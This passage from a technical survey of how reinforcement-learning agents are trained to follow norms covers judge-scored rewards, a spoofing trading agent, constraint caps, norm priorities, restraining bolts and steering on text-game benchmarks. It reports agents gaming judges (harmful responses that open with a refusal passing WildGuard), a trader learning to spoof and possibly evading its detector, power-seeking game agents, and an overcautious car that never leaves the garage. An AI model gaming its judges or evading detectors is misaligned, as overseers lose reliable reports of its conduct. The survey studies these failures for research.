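|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Yes-or-no verdict | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Probability, plus helpfulness on other prompts | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |

The yes-or-no reward still made attacks less successful, so a developer who checked only the attack benchmark would have accepted it. The helpfulness term gave the best results on Llama, but the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from refusing 17.9% of borderline prompts to 70.2% and 26.6%.

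When Lee and colleagues used WildGuard as the judge, they saw the same weakness that Feng and colleagues found. In one of two runs, the share of responses to harmful prompts that were harmful but confidently passed by WildGuard rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses that caused the increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Only one of the two tracking judges detected the increase, because the other also accepted most of these responses. No person checked the responses.

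People checked 200 responses from runs with Jev. Of the responses that Jev had confidently passed and a tracking judge had flagged, they marked only 13.3% as harmful, so the tracking judges had greatly overstated the problem. However, the two annotators often disagreed. Of the ten confidently passed responses that the final human labels marked as harmful, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. The sample is small, but it gives designers little reason to expect that a stronger model will catch what a cheaper judge misses.

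### A trader that learned not to spoof

In financial markets, spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, usually to create a false impression of demand. No single order is forbidden, so a detector has to look at the sequence of orders. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) wrote a program that spoofs in a simulated stock market and trained a neural network to recognise its behaviour from 20 actions at a time. On about 522,000 test sequences, the network raised 36 false alarms and missed one case.

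Byrd then trained an agent to maximise profit, and it learned to spoof without any encouragement. To discourage this, Byrd multiplied the reward for closing a profitable position by the detector's doubt:

r′ = r · (1 − Θ),

where Θ is the detector's output, between 0 and 1. At Θ = 0.9, a profit of $1,000 counts as $100. Multiplication gave the post-office clerk no reason to help, but it suits a prohibition better when the forbidden conduct is what brings in the reward. Byrd scaled only profits, which is essential, because scaling losses as well would have made failed spoofing less costly.

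A second version left the reward alone and used the detector to make suspicious actions less likely. Average results per simulated day were:

| Agent | Detector output | Agent's profit | Order-book traders' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Profit only | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Scaled reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Less likely to choose suspicious actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

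The guided agents earned about a third as much as the spoofing agent, but avoided its occasional enormous losses. Byrd concludes that they trade profitably without spoofing. But the agent with the scaled reward earned almost 50 times as much as the one that couldn't cancel orders, and the order-book traders, the main victims of spoofing, lost almost 50 times as much.

The agent might have achieved this by honestly using a wider range of actions. It might also have found a form of manipulation that the detector doesn't recognise, since the detector had learned from variations on a single spoofing program. Byrd counts behaviour as spoofing only if the detector responds to it, and acknowledges that the method can't inhibit anything else. An independent review of the guided agents' orders would help settle the question.

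### Keeping a norm after the supervisor leaves

A judge that scores every action has to be present throughout training. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studied what happens when the judge leaves. Its agent moves around a five-by-five grid and loses 0.045 points for each step forward. The judge, called a "caregiver", gives the agent 0.4 points for reaching a green square. Ignoring discounting, reaching a green square three steps away yields a net 0.4 − 0.135 = 0.265 points with the caregiver present and −0.135 without. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, the agent soon stopped going to the square.

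Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the agent a second neural network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. The agent maximised

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i,

where R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s is the caregiver's reward, R_i is the network's prediction, and P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. This agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. After practising with one obstacle, it could also use the predicted rewards to learn grids with five.

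The method also worked for helping. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached its goal, which required the agent to move a boulder out of the way. With the predicted reward, the agent kept moving boulders for the other player after the caregiver left.

Once the agent no longer depends on the caregiver, the caregiver can no longer correct it. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the reward-predicting network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's predicted reward rose after the caregiver left, but it reached fewer goals because it had learned to move in loops that the network wrongly rewarded. Each step forward subtracts 0.045 points, so if the network wrongly adds more than that for a pointless step, the agent gains by repeating it.

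More data would reduce such errors, and in these experiments each doubling cut the network's average squared error roughly tenfold. But more data wouldn't help if the caregiver rewarded the wrong thing. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver might naturally praise the agent for moving the boulder, instead of waiting for the other player to reach its goal. The agent would then learn to value moving boulders, whether or not anyone needed to get past.

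## Constraints, priorities and violation budgets

Designers who use a weighted sum have to choose a weight for the normative reward. Even if that reward is accurate, a longer detour or a new way to score points can make a good weight too small. Designers can instead specify the behaviour they want, for example by capping the average number of violations and letting training find a weight that meets the cap. They can also put norms first, so that the agent compares task rewards only among actions that are compliant enough. A third option is to set a violation budget for each episode, so that good conduct in one episode can't make up for bad conduct in another.

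### A weight that training adjusts

With a cap, the designers' problem becomes

maximise J_task(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_C(π) is the expected number of violations per episode under policy π, and d is the cap. The standard method introduces a number λ ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier, and combines the two quantities:

L(π, λ) = J_task(π) − λ·[J_C(π) − d].

For a given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent simply maximises J_task − λ·J_C. This is a weighted sum in which each violation costs λ points, but here λ changes during training. After each update of the policy, the training program measures the average number of violations per episode, Ĉ, and sets

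λ ← max(0, λ + η·(Ĉ − d)),

where η is a small step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a "learned price of constraint violation".

Suppose an agent can take a short route that breaks a norm once, for a task return of 6.56, or a clean route, for 5.31. The designers allow one violation in every four trips (d = 0.25) and set η = 0.1. At λ = 0 the agent takes the short route, and each update raises λ by 0.1 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.075. After 17 updates λ is 1.275, more than the 1.25 points the short route gains, so the agent switches to the clean one. Each update then lowers λ by 0.025 until the short route is better again. In the long run λ stays close to 1.25, and the agent breaks the norm on a quarter of its trips, the maximum allowed.

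If roadworks during training mean that the agent loses 4.27 points by taking the clean route, λ rises to about 4.27. If the designers multiply the task reward by 10, λ rises to about 12.5. The cap stays the same in both cases. If the agent already meets the cap, λ stays at zero. In the Craftax experiments, Singh and colleagues found that λ rose only when the cap was tighter than the unconstrained agent's violation rate.

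*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound on how far the average can exceed the cap. Each update adds at least η·(Ĉ − d) to λ, so after K updates the average excess is at most

(λ_K − λ_0) / (η·K).

With λ near 1.3 after 1,000 updates, the bound is about 0.013 violations per trip. It fails if the designers cap λ, as Singh and colleagues did, and λ stays at the cap.

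The bound also applies to the average over all of training, not to the final policy. In the two-route example, designers who stop training at an arbitrary moment get an agent that breaks the norm on every trip or on none. Larger agents can similarly alternate between violations and excessive caution. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the delay between a change in the agent's behaviour and the change in λ, which leaves the penalty too small for a while and then makes it too large.

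The basic update makes λ respond only to the accumulated excess. A common remedy for the resulting oscillation, also used in other control systems, is to make λ respond to the current excess and its rate of change as well. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of the disturbances that affect the agent's violations and reports less oscillation in simulated environments.

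### Norms before task reward

Under a cap, the agent still trades normative return against task return at a rate set by the current value of λ. A lexicographic rule has no such rate because normative return always takes priority. The agent learns separate estimates of each action's normative return and task return. It keeps only the actions with the highest estimated normative return, then picks the one among them with the highest estimated task return.

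*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) illustrates the rule with a self-driving taxi that has a customer waiting nearby. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the taxi is not allowed to stop on the road because there is a parking spot close by.

| Action | Task return | Normative return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
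| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

Under the lexicographic rule, the taxi drives at 50 km/h. A weighted sum would lead to the same choice at any weight above 40. If stopping were worth 1,000 points, the weight would have to exceed 940, but the lexicographic rule would still select 50 km/h. Alcaraz advises against treating violations as penalties on the task reward, because no weight is certain to be large enough if the task reward has no upper limit.

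Alcaraz also recommends a discount factor of 1 for violations when episodes are finite. A lower factor would make the agent treat a distant but unavoidable violation as less serious than an immediate one.

Norm-guided reinforcement learning, the method in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, follows the same order. An action earns −1 if a theorem prover finds that it violates the norms, and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty doesn't matter, since multiplying it by 1,000 doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

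A single penalty for any violation causes problems when one violation creates another duty. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives an example from driving. A car must keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the one behind comes closer, the car should slow down to leave more room in front. Philosophers call the second rule a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after a breach of the first.

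The standard test simulates a merchant that gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. Bandits attack it in dangerous areas, where it can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape, which fails. Its norms forbid it to enter these areas and require it to hand over its goods if bandits attack. When the map forced a norm-guided merchant through a dangerous area, it fought. It had already broken the first norm, so it received a penalty of −1 whichever action it took, and fighting let it keep the goods.

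A later version of the method breaks such ties by counting the norms each action violates, and with this change the merchant hands over its goods. The agent still gives priority to avoiding violations across the whole journey. On a map where avoiding one dangerous area meant passing through two others, the merchant deliberately entered the first.

### When strict priority costs too much

Strict priority can sacrifice a great deal of task return for almost no normative gain. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of collision, so the car never leaves the garage, where the risk is zero. It would still stay there if the risk of a trip fell from one in a thousand to one in a billion, or if the journey were more important.

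Errors in learning can have the same effect. If two equally safe actions have estimated normative returns of −0.001 and −0.002, the agent discards the second because of noise and never compares their task returns.

Alcaraz's answer is a tolerance margin δ. The agent keeps every action whose normative return is within δ of the best, then compares task returns. Suppose it has these options:

| Action | Normative return | Task return |
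|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Under the strict rule, the agent picks a. With δ = 0.3, it also considers c and picks it for the extra 5 points. It still rejects b, however many points b earns. With a margin of one collision in a million trips, the car could leave the garage for a trip safer than that.

The margin solves the garage problem, but it limits only the normative loss, regardless of how much the agent gains in exchange. With δ = 0.3, the agent would also accept c for a task return of 10.01. The agent applies the margin at every decision, too, so over ten decisions it could accept up to three more expected violations than necessary.

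Alcaraz suggests designers could instead set the margin as a percentage of the range between the best and worst normative returns. At 10%, the margin in the table is 0.1 and the agent selects a. But adding an option with nine expected violations would raise the margin to 0.9 and lead the agent to select c, even though it would never choose the new option. A fixed margin avoids this, and designers can state it as a tolerable risk.

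### Restraining bolts

Another way to handle duties that follow a violation is to give each norm its own penalty. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan do this with normative restraining bolts in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024). De Giacomo and colleagues had used the term "restraining bolt", which comes from a *Star Wars* device that keeps droids obedient, in 2019 for a method that rewards an agent whenever its history satisfies a logical formula.

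In the normative version, each formula describes a violation. The merchant violates the norm "reach the market before sunset" if it has left home and the sun sets before it gets to the market. A program turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with a few states that changes state based on a description of each step. When the automaton reaches its final state, the agent receives the penalty. The agent also observes the automaton's state, so the process remains Markov even though the norm depends on the past.

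After a violation, the automaton returns to its initial state to detect the next one. If the norm requires the agent to maintain a condition until a deadline, the automaton returns only to its previous state, and the agent receives another penalty for each further step in violation. A permission creates an exception by giving a reward equal to the penalty. For example, the merchant loses 100 points for cutting wood but gets them back if it had no wood yet, so it can cut wood once without a net penalty.

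### Why compliance rewards can fail

A formula for compliance with "do not cut wood" is true on every step when the merchant isn't cutting wood, so an agent rewarded for satisfying it can collect the reward repeatedly. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan show that in one small environment no size of reward works.

The merchant earns 50 points for each resource it gathers and 100 for each one it sells, with γ = 0.9. Let r be the reward for each compliant step. To make leaving the tree alone worthwhile, r must be larger than the value of the wood:

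r > 50 + 100γ⁶ = 103.14.

But the merchant can also stay among the bandits and try to escape 15 times, collecting r each time, before the episode ends with a loss of 50 points. It prefers to finish its journey only if r is below 59.99. No value of r satisfies both conditions, so the merchant either cuts the wood or stays with the bandits.

If the designers use a penalty instead, it must still exceed 103.14 for the merchant to leave the tree alone. But staying with the bandits no longer earns anything, so the penalty has no upper limit.

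Separate penalties also solve the problem of the fighting merchant. Neufeld and colleagues set a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods during an attack. A merchant attacked in a dangerous area therefore loses 5 points in total if it hands over its goods and 125 if it fights. The trained merchant handed over its goods in the first area, which it couldn't avoid, and stayed out of the second, although it could have gathered more there. It had a reason to avoid the second area only because the automaton had returned to its initial state after the first violation.

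### Turning a ranking into penalties

The 2024 penalties came from trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), instead calculate penalties from a ranking of the norms. Their ordered restraining bolts use the convex hull and linear programming, as ethical embedding does, to find the smallest penalties that make the best policy respect the ranking. They prove that, when the norms don't conflict, a policy that is best for every norm minimises the discounted number of violations of each.

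In one example of conflicting norms, a merchant should reach the market before sunset and avoid dangerous areas, but the only way to the market leads through one. The market norm ranks higher. With only the danger norm, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both norms, it went through the first dangerous area, avoided the second, and reached the market by sunset.

The penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the deadline norm ranked higher. Reaching the market also earns task reward, which presumably offsets part of the penalty incurred on the way. For the two pacifist norms, the calculated penalties were 2.9 and 67.7, well below the hand-picked 5 and 120.

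The agent keeps a separate estimate for each norm, so designers can suspend a norm by leaving its estimate out of the sum, although they may have to recalculate the penalties. In one test, a permission to cut wood took effect after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut wood from the next one, and then obeyed the prohibition again. But the remaining estimates describe an agent that follows the old norms, so after a larger change the agent may need more training to find the best policy.

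The calculation is expensive. For the two conflicting norms on this small map, it took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory. A Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts has far too many states for it. The Pac-Man study by Neufeld and colleagues therefore searches for penalties. For each set of norms, a program tries 100 combinations between 50 and 5,000 points, trains five neural-network agents with each, and scores the results as follows:

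average game score ÷ highest possible score + Σ b^w(i) · (share of possible violations of norm i avoided).

Here w(i) is the rank of norm i, and more important norms have higher ranks. A large enough b makes the ranking strict, while a smaller b lets a large improvement on a minor norm outweigh a slight loss on a major one. At b = 10, avoiding 1% more of the violations of a rank-two norm counts as much as avoiding 10% more of the violations of a rank-one norm, or raising the game score from zero to its maximum. Designers who choose b therefore set exchange rates again, but only for selecting among trained agents.

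In one test, an obligation to eat a ghost early in the game ranked above a ban on eating orange ghosts. Raising b improved compliance with the obligation only slightly but considerably increased violations of the ban, a trade-off that the weaker ranking is meant to prevent.

The main results below use two learning algorithms, DQN and PPO. DQN estimates the value of each action, while PPO adjusts the policy directly. Each row is an average over 20 agents, with 10,000 games per agent. A "missed ghost" means the agent failed to eat a ghost before its score reached 100.

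| Norms | Algorithm | Missed ghosts per game | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| Never eat a ghost | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | PPO | 0.056 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Both, with eating ranked first | PPO | 0.036 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Both, with eating ranked first | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
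| Both, plus a pause after eating | PPO | 0.033 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

The agents that never ate ghosts lost about 620 points on average. The uneaten ghosts were worth about 740, and winning more games accounted for part of the difference. When the two norms conflicted, the PPO agents ate almost exactly one ghost per game, the fewest that can satisfy the higher-ranked norm. They also nearly always obeyed the contrary-to-duty norm, which required a pause after eating.

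The DQN agents had the same penalties for the two conflicting norms as the PPO agents but won only 18% of their games. DQN agents that learned from images of the screen managed the simpler sets of norms but failed on the conflicting ones. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the failure on the conflicting norms to the delay between passing up a ghost and receiving the penalty. Well-chosen penalties are therefore not enough if the learning algorithm can't connect them to the acts that caused them.

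### A budget for each episode

Restraining bolts and caps both add up violations across episodes, so a very bad episode can hide behind several good ones. Singh and colleagues prevent this with a utility, a single number that they calculate from each episode's totals before taking any average:

u(R, v) = σ(12·(k + 0.5 − v)) · R − v.

R is the episode's game score, v is the number of violations and k is the budget. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is close to 1 while the agent is within its budget and close to 0 once the agent exceeds it. The task reward therefore depends on compliance, which reverses the rule that gave credit for brevity only to correct answers.

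Suppose the budget is one killing, an agent without any scores 32 points, and each killing adds 2.5 points:

| Killings | Game score | Weighted sum, 1 point per killing | Per-episode utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 1 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 33.4 |
| 2 | 37.0 | 35.0 | −1.9 |

The second killing raises the agent's score as much as the first under the weighted sum, but removes almost its entire score under the per-episode utility.

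Suppose one agent kills once in every episode, while another kills nobody in half its episodes and two creatures in the other half. Both average 34.5 points and one killing, so they score the same under any weighted sum. The average utility is 33.4 for the first agent and 15.1 for the second. If G denotes an episode's totals and u the utility, a method that averages first maximises u(E[G]), while the per-episode method maximises E[u(G)]. The two are the same for a weighted sum but can differ for a utility with a gate.

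To train on this utility, Singh and colleagues reward the agent at each step for the change in u. These changes add up exactly to the utility of the whole episode only when γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, which Singh and colleagues used for most runs, they estimate that discounting shifts the return by up to 3 or 4 points. The agent also observes its running totals, because whether another killing would exceed the violation budget depends on how many it has already committed.

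### The Craftax comparison

Singh and colleagues compared this method with three others on three norms. Besides No Killing, which protects harmless creatures, and Proportional Force, which even the unconstrained agent hardly ever broke, they used Sustainability, which counts each unit of wood beyond eight per episode as a violation. The 183 training runs, with three random seeds per setting, were:

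| Agents | Runs |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained, or with a flat penalty | 30 |
| Weighted sum, five weights | 45 |
| Average cap of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 violations | 36 |
| Per-episode utility with no tolerance, stated or learned | 18 |
| Per-episode budget of 1, 2 or 4 violations, on two norms | 18 |
| Weighted sum with running totals visible | 18 |
| Repeats with γ = 1 | 18 |

For some of the flat-penalty agents, training episodes also ended early, at either the first or fourth violation. Singh and colleagues then tested every agent in the same version of the game, where violations neither lowered the score nor ended the episode. They counted every creature killed. The game's achievement flags record only the first kill of each type in an episode, so the flags would not have identified the worst episodes.

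Under strict compliance with No Killing, every method kept about 84% of the unconstrained agent's score of 37.05. Singh and colleagues had expected the averages to be similar, because the averages depend only on the occupancy measure, which does not reflect how many killings occur in the same episode. If one method had beaten the others on these averages, they would have taken it as a sign that the others were poorly tuned.

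The differences appeared in the worst episodes. For No Killing, with about 2,400 test episodes per agent type, the results were:

| Training method | Mean score | Episodes with more than one killing | Mean killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average cap of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

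The comparison between the budget and the cap is less confounded because those agents had nearly equal averages. The budget cut the number of episodes with more than one killing by about two thirds, but such episodes were already rare under the cap.

The weighted-sum agent scored about a point more, and Singh and colleagues say that this mismatch favours it. In the worst episodes, the mismatch more likely counts against it, because agents with higher scores on this frontier tend to kill more. This one killed at nearly twice the average rate of the other two. With another weight, a weighted-sum agent scored 32.9 and averaged 1.18 killings in its worst tenth, so a weight in between might have come much closer to the cap's 1.14. This is more likely because the cap is itself a weighted sum with an adjustable weight.

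The gate in the objective, rather than access to the running totals, seems to explain the result. When Singh and colleagues gave the totals to weighted-sum agents, the agents scored 32.5 and averaged 1.12 killings in their worst tenth, close to the 1.18 for the agent without the totals.

The budget also didn't measurably lower the score compared with the cap. The budget agent scored 2.90 ± 1.06 points below the unconstrained agent, and the capped agent scored 2.72 ± 1.70 points below it. A larger budget brought no benefit. With budgets of 1, 2 and 4 killings, the mean scores were 34.2, 34.0 and 33.2, while killings in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10.

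The gap was much wider on Sustainability. At scores of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations under the budget and 3.73 under the cap. But this evidence is weaker, because one seed collapsed and the agent had little to gain from using its budget. An extra unit of wood was worth only about 1.1 points, and the utility subtracted 1 point for it.

All these results come from one game with three seeds per setting. For No Killing, the budget agent killed at least once in 48% of episodes according to one of the paper's two tables and 56% according to the other. The figures for the worst episodes are more useful and support a modest advantage for the budget when designers care about every episode.

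The study also shows a risk of learning a utility from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of episodes labelled with their own rule. For Proportional Force, no episode in the examples had more than one violation. At a score of 40, the network gave a utility of −21.9 for three violations and −26.2 for one, so the worse conduct received the higher value. Agents trained on the learned utility scored about 1.5 points less than those trained on the stated rule and were no safer.

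A stated budget also has weaknesses. It depends on where an episode begins and ends, so splitting a robot's working day into two episodes doubles the number of violations the budget allows. Once the agent has exceeded the budget, it still loses a point for each further violation, but it has little reason to finish its job because it can earn almost no more task reward. Designers who want an agent to recover well from a mistake would have to add a separate reward for that, much as restraining bolts add a separate penalty for fighting.

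## Steering a trained agent's choices towards norms

Caps, priorities and budgets all change what an agent learns. Designers who already have an agent trained for task reward can instead leave it as it is and correct its choices while it acts. A second model scores each action available at that moment, and the program mixes those scores with the agent's own preferences. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, use a weighted average:

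π(a) = (1 − α)·P_task(a) + α·P_norm(a).

P_task(a) is the probability that the trained agent assigns to action a. P_norm(a) is higher when the second model rates action a as less likely to break the norm. The steering strength α ranges from 0, which leaves the agent's choices unchanged, to 1, where P_task has no effect.

Suppose a character in a game meets a guard, and the second model is a classifier that detects killing:

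| Action | P_task | P_norm | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the guard | 66.5% | 0.9% | 53.4% | 14.0% |
| Lie to the guard | 24.5% | 49.5% | 29.5% | 44.5% |
| Leave | 9.0% | 49.5% | 17.1% | 41.4% |

Killing is still the most likely choice at α = 0.2 but the least likely at α = 0.8. Lying becomes more common at both strengths because this classifier detects only killing. With averaging, a higher P_norm always raises an action's probability. This avoids the flaw in GG-shaped, the post-office clerk whose formula could make a kind act less likely.

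Averaging the two probabilities has two drawbacks. Killing keeps at least 1 − α of its original probability, however certain the classifier is. When no action breaks the norm, P_norm is about a third for each of the three actions, so at α = 0.8 the agent's most probable action falls from 66.5% to 40%, and the agent plays worse without avoiding any violation. Multiplying the probabilities, as Harrison and colleagues did, avoids both problems. Killing would fall to 3.5% in the example, and the agent's action probabilities would stay the same in a harmless scene.

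### No planning ahead

Steering corrects one choice at a time, so it doesn't by itself lead an agent to a way of complying that loses less reward. Suppose one passage leads to a treasure worth 10 points, but the agent can reach it only by killing a guard. A second passage, with no guard, leads to a treasure worth 8 points. The door of each passage locks behind the agent.

Suppose an agent can earn 10 points by taking one passage and killing a guard, or 8 points by taking a second passage and killing nobody. An agent trained only for points takes the first passage. Steering doesn't prevent this, because walking into a passage harms nobody and the classifier gives both the same score. If steering then stops the agent from killing the guard, the agent gets nothing. An agent trained with a 5-point penalty for killing would value the first passage at 5 points and the second at 8, so it would take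 the second. Neither agent kills the guard, but the steered agent loses 10 points, compared with 2 for the retrained agent.

In return, designers can change the norm by swapping the classifier, without retraining the agent. The agent also never trains on the classifier's scores, so it cannot learn to exploit their errors.

### Text games with moral labels

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on text games. For the 2021 benchmark Jiminy Cricket, Hendrycks and colleagues went through more than 400,000 lines of source code to label the morally significant actions in 25 commercial adventure games from the 1980s. Each immoral act has a severity from 1 to 3, and an agent's immorality score is the total severity of its harm to others in an episode. The games often reward immoral acts. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

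Their main method subtracts 10 from the estimated value of any action that a classifier judges immoral, which in effect bans it. They applied this during training, so the agent could learn to play under the ban. They also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward instead, and repeated both methods with the true labels in place of the classifier:

| Method | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
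| No correction | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Lower reward, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Lower action value, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Lower reward, true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Lower action value, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Lowering the action's value worked better than applying a penalty, but the comparison is uneven because a penalty of 0.5 still leaves many immoral acts worthwhile. The main method reduced immorality by 64% according to the paper's text, but by 39% according to the figures in its tables. About half of that 39% reduction came from two of the 25 games. No agent completed even 4% of the average game, so the nearly equal completion rates are weak evidence that behaving morally loses an agent few points.

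MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, is larger and easier to play. It has 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes, and the agent picks from a list of actions instead of typing commands. Its labels cover four things:

- Points are the share of a game's available points that the agent earns.
- Ethical violations are of 13 kinds, such as deception, stealing and killing.
- Power is the agent's influence through physical effects, money, social standing and well-being.
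- Disutility is the number of scenes where the agent makes other characters worse off.

Researchers scale the last three so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. A violation score of 162 therefore means 62% more violations than random play.

Pan and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise points tended to seek power and behave unethically. They also built an agent with an "artificial conscience" that lowers the value of harmful actions during training, and they prompted GPT-4 to play as a good and moral person. The language-model results are now dated, but later studies still use the trained agents for comparison.

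### Points lost and violations avoided

Mujtaba and colleagues chose ten of the benchmark's 30 test games, favouring those with a wide range of misconduct and leaving out the longest. They trained a separate agent for points in each game. They then trained classifiers on other games, one for each of the ten most common violations, the four kinds of power, and disutility. Each steered agent used one classifier at a time, so the violation and power scores below are averages over agents with different targets:

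| Agent | Points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.7% | 162.1 | 163.7 |
| α = 0.2 | 19.2% | 106.0 | 103.1 |
| α = 0.4 | 16.7% | 101.8 | 98.9 |
| α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100.1 | 96.4 |
| α = 0.6 | 14.9% | 99.0 | 94.8 |
| α = 0.8 | 13.0% | 96.4 | 89.9 |
| α = 1 | 11.9% | 94.7 | 87.9 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7% | 105.7 | 106.3 |
| Random choice | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |

Most of the change occurs by α = 0.2, where the agent loses about a third of its points and its violation score falls by 56. Raising α to 1 lowers its points by another 7 percentage points and its violation score by only 11 more. At α = 1 the agent earns no more points than random play, as expected of an agent that ignores points.

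Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering produces more ethical behaviour than the artificial conscience, which holds at the higher steering strengths, but the agent with the conscience has the better trade-off between points and violations. Its violation score is almost the same as that of the agent steered at α = 0.2, and it keeps 93% of the unsteered agent's points, compared with 65%. This is consistent with the guard example, since an agent corrected during training can learn compliant routes that still earn points. When Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the agent with the conscience at α = 0.2, its points fell to 18.3%, while its violation score fell only to 104.0.

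They also ran two language-model agents, using the small LLaMA 2 7B instead of GPT-4. An instruction to behave morally lowered the violation score from 103.6 to 97.0. Both agents earned less than 13% of the points, so they played barely better than chance.

### Steering in the wrong direction

Mujtaba and colleagues also steered their agents towards violations to test whether the method could undo earlier training. It did so for the agent with the artificial conscience, whose killing score rose from 102.3 to 163.0 at α = 0.8, about the level of the agent trained only for points. Anyone who can change the classifier's target can therefore use the method to remove good conduct as easily as to add it.

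The same test on the ordinary agent serves as a control. At α = 0.2, steering towards violations reduced its points to 19.3% and its overall violation score to 107.8, almost the same results as steering away from them. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the agent was already committing many violations and that false alarms skewed the results. A simpler explanation is that mixing in any second set of preferences makes the agent more random, and random play has a violation score of 100. Mixing in equal probabilities for all actions, with no classifier, would test this.

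The scores for single attributes at α = 0.8 separate the two effects better:

| Attribute | Unsteered | Steered away | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 141.8 | 70.6 | 158.8 |
| Killing | 162.2 | 74.1 | 144.4 |
| Physical harm | 180.5 | 75.5 | 145.9 |
| Stealing | 134.4 | 87.8 | 136.6 |
| Unfairness | 171.7 | 103.1 | 101.6 |

The gap between the last two columns measures how much the classifier contributes. It is large for deception, killing and physical harm, so steering works on those. There is no gap for unfairness, so the whole fall from 171.7 would probably have happened without a classifier.

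The unfairness classifier was also the least accurate, at 67%. The average across classifiers was 88.8%, but violations are so rare that even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms. From the published scores, about 45% of the choices flagged as physical harm carried that label, compared with 11% for killing and little more than 1% for unfairness. False alarms affect steering less than these figures suggest, because steering depends on how the scores of actions in the same scene compare. If the classifier overrates all of them equally, P_norm doesn't change.

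### Lying instead of killing

Agents steered away from killing also tended to commit less physical harm, partly because the benchmark labels every killing as physical harm. Killing, stealing, and both physical and non-physical harm were also positively correlated with seeking power.

Deception and spying increased, while killing, harm and power decreased. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute this to the games, which often offer a milder violation as the alternative to a serious one. In the guard example, an agent that is steered away from killing will lie more often.

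The overall violation score can't reflect that improvement. It counts scenes where the agent commits a violation, so a scene with a lie counts as much as a scene with a killing. This helps explain why the agent steered against killing at full strength had a killing score of 50.4 but still had an overall score of 94.7. Designers who think killing is worse than lying need to look at the separate scores or weight them.

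Even perfect labels don't remove the problem. An agent that used the true labels to minimise one attribute at a time still had an average overall violation score of 82.3 and earned 13.1% of the points. In some scenes every available action is a violation, and some achievements require a violation.

### What an average over games hides

The games differ greatly in how much they reward misconduct. The unsteered agent's trespassing score averaged 197 across the ten games, with a standard deviation of 325. Nine scores of 95 and one of 1,115 would give almost exactly those figures. At α = 0.5 the average was 93 and the standard deviation 22, so the improvement may come largely from one or two games. The reductions in the trespassing, stealing, spying and money scores were not statistically significant. The paper reports the physical harm score at α = 0.5 as 85.2 in one table and 104 in another.

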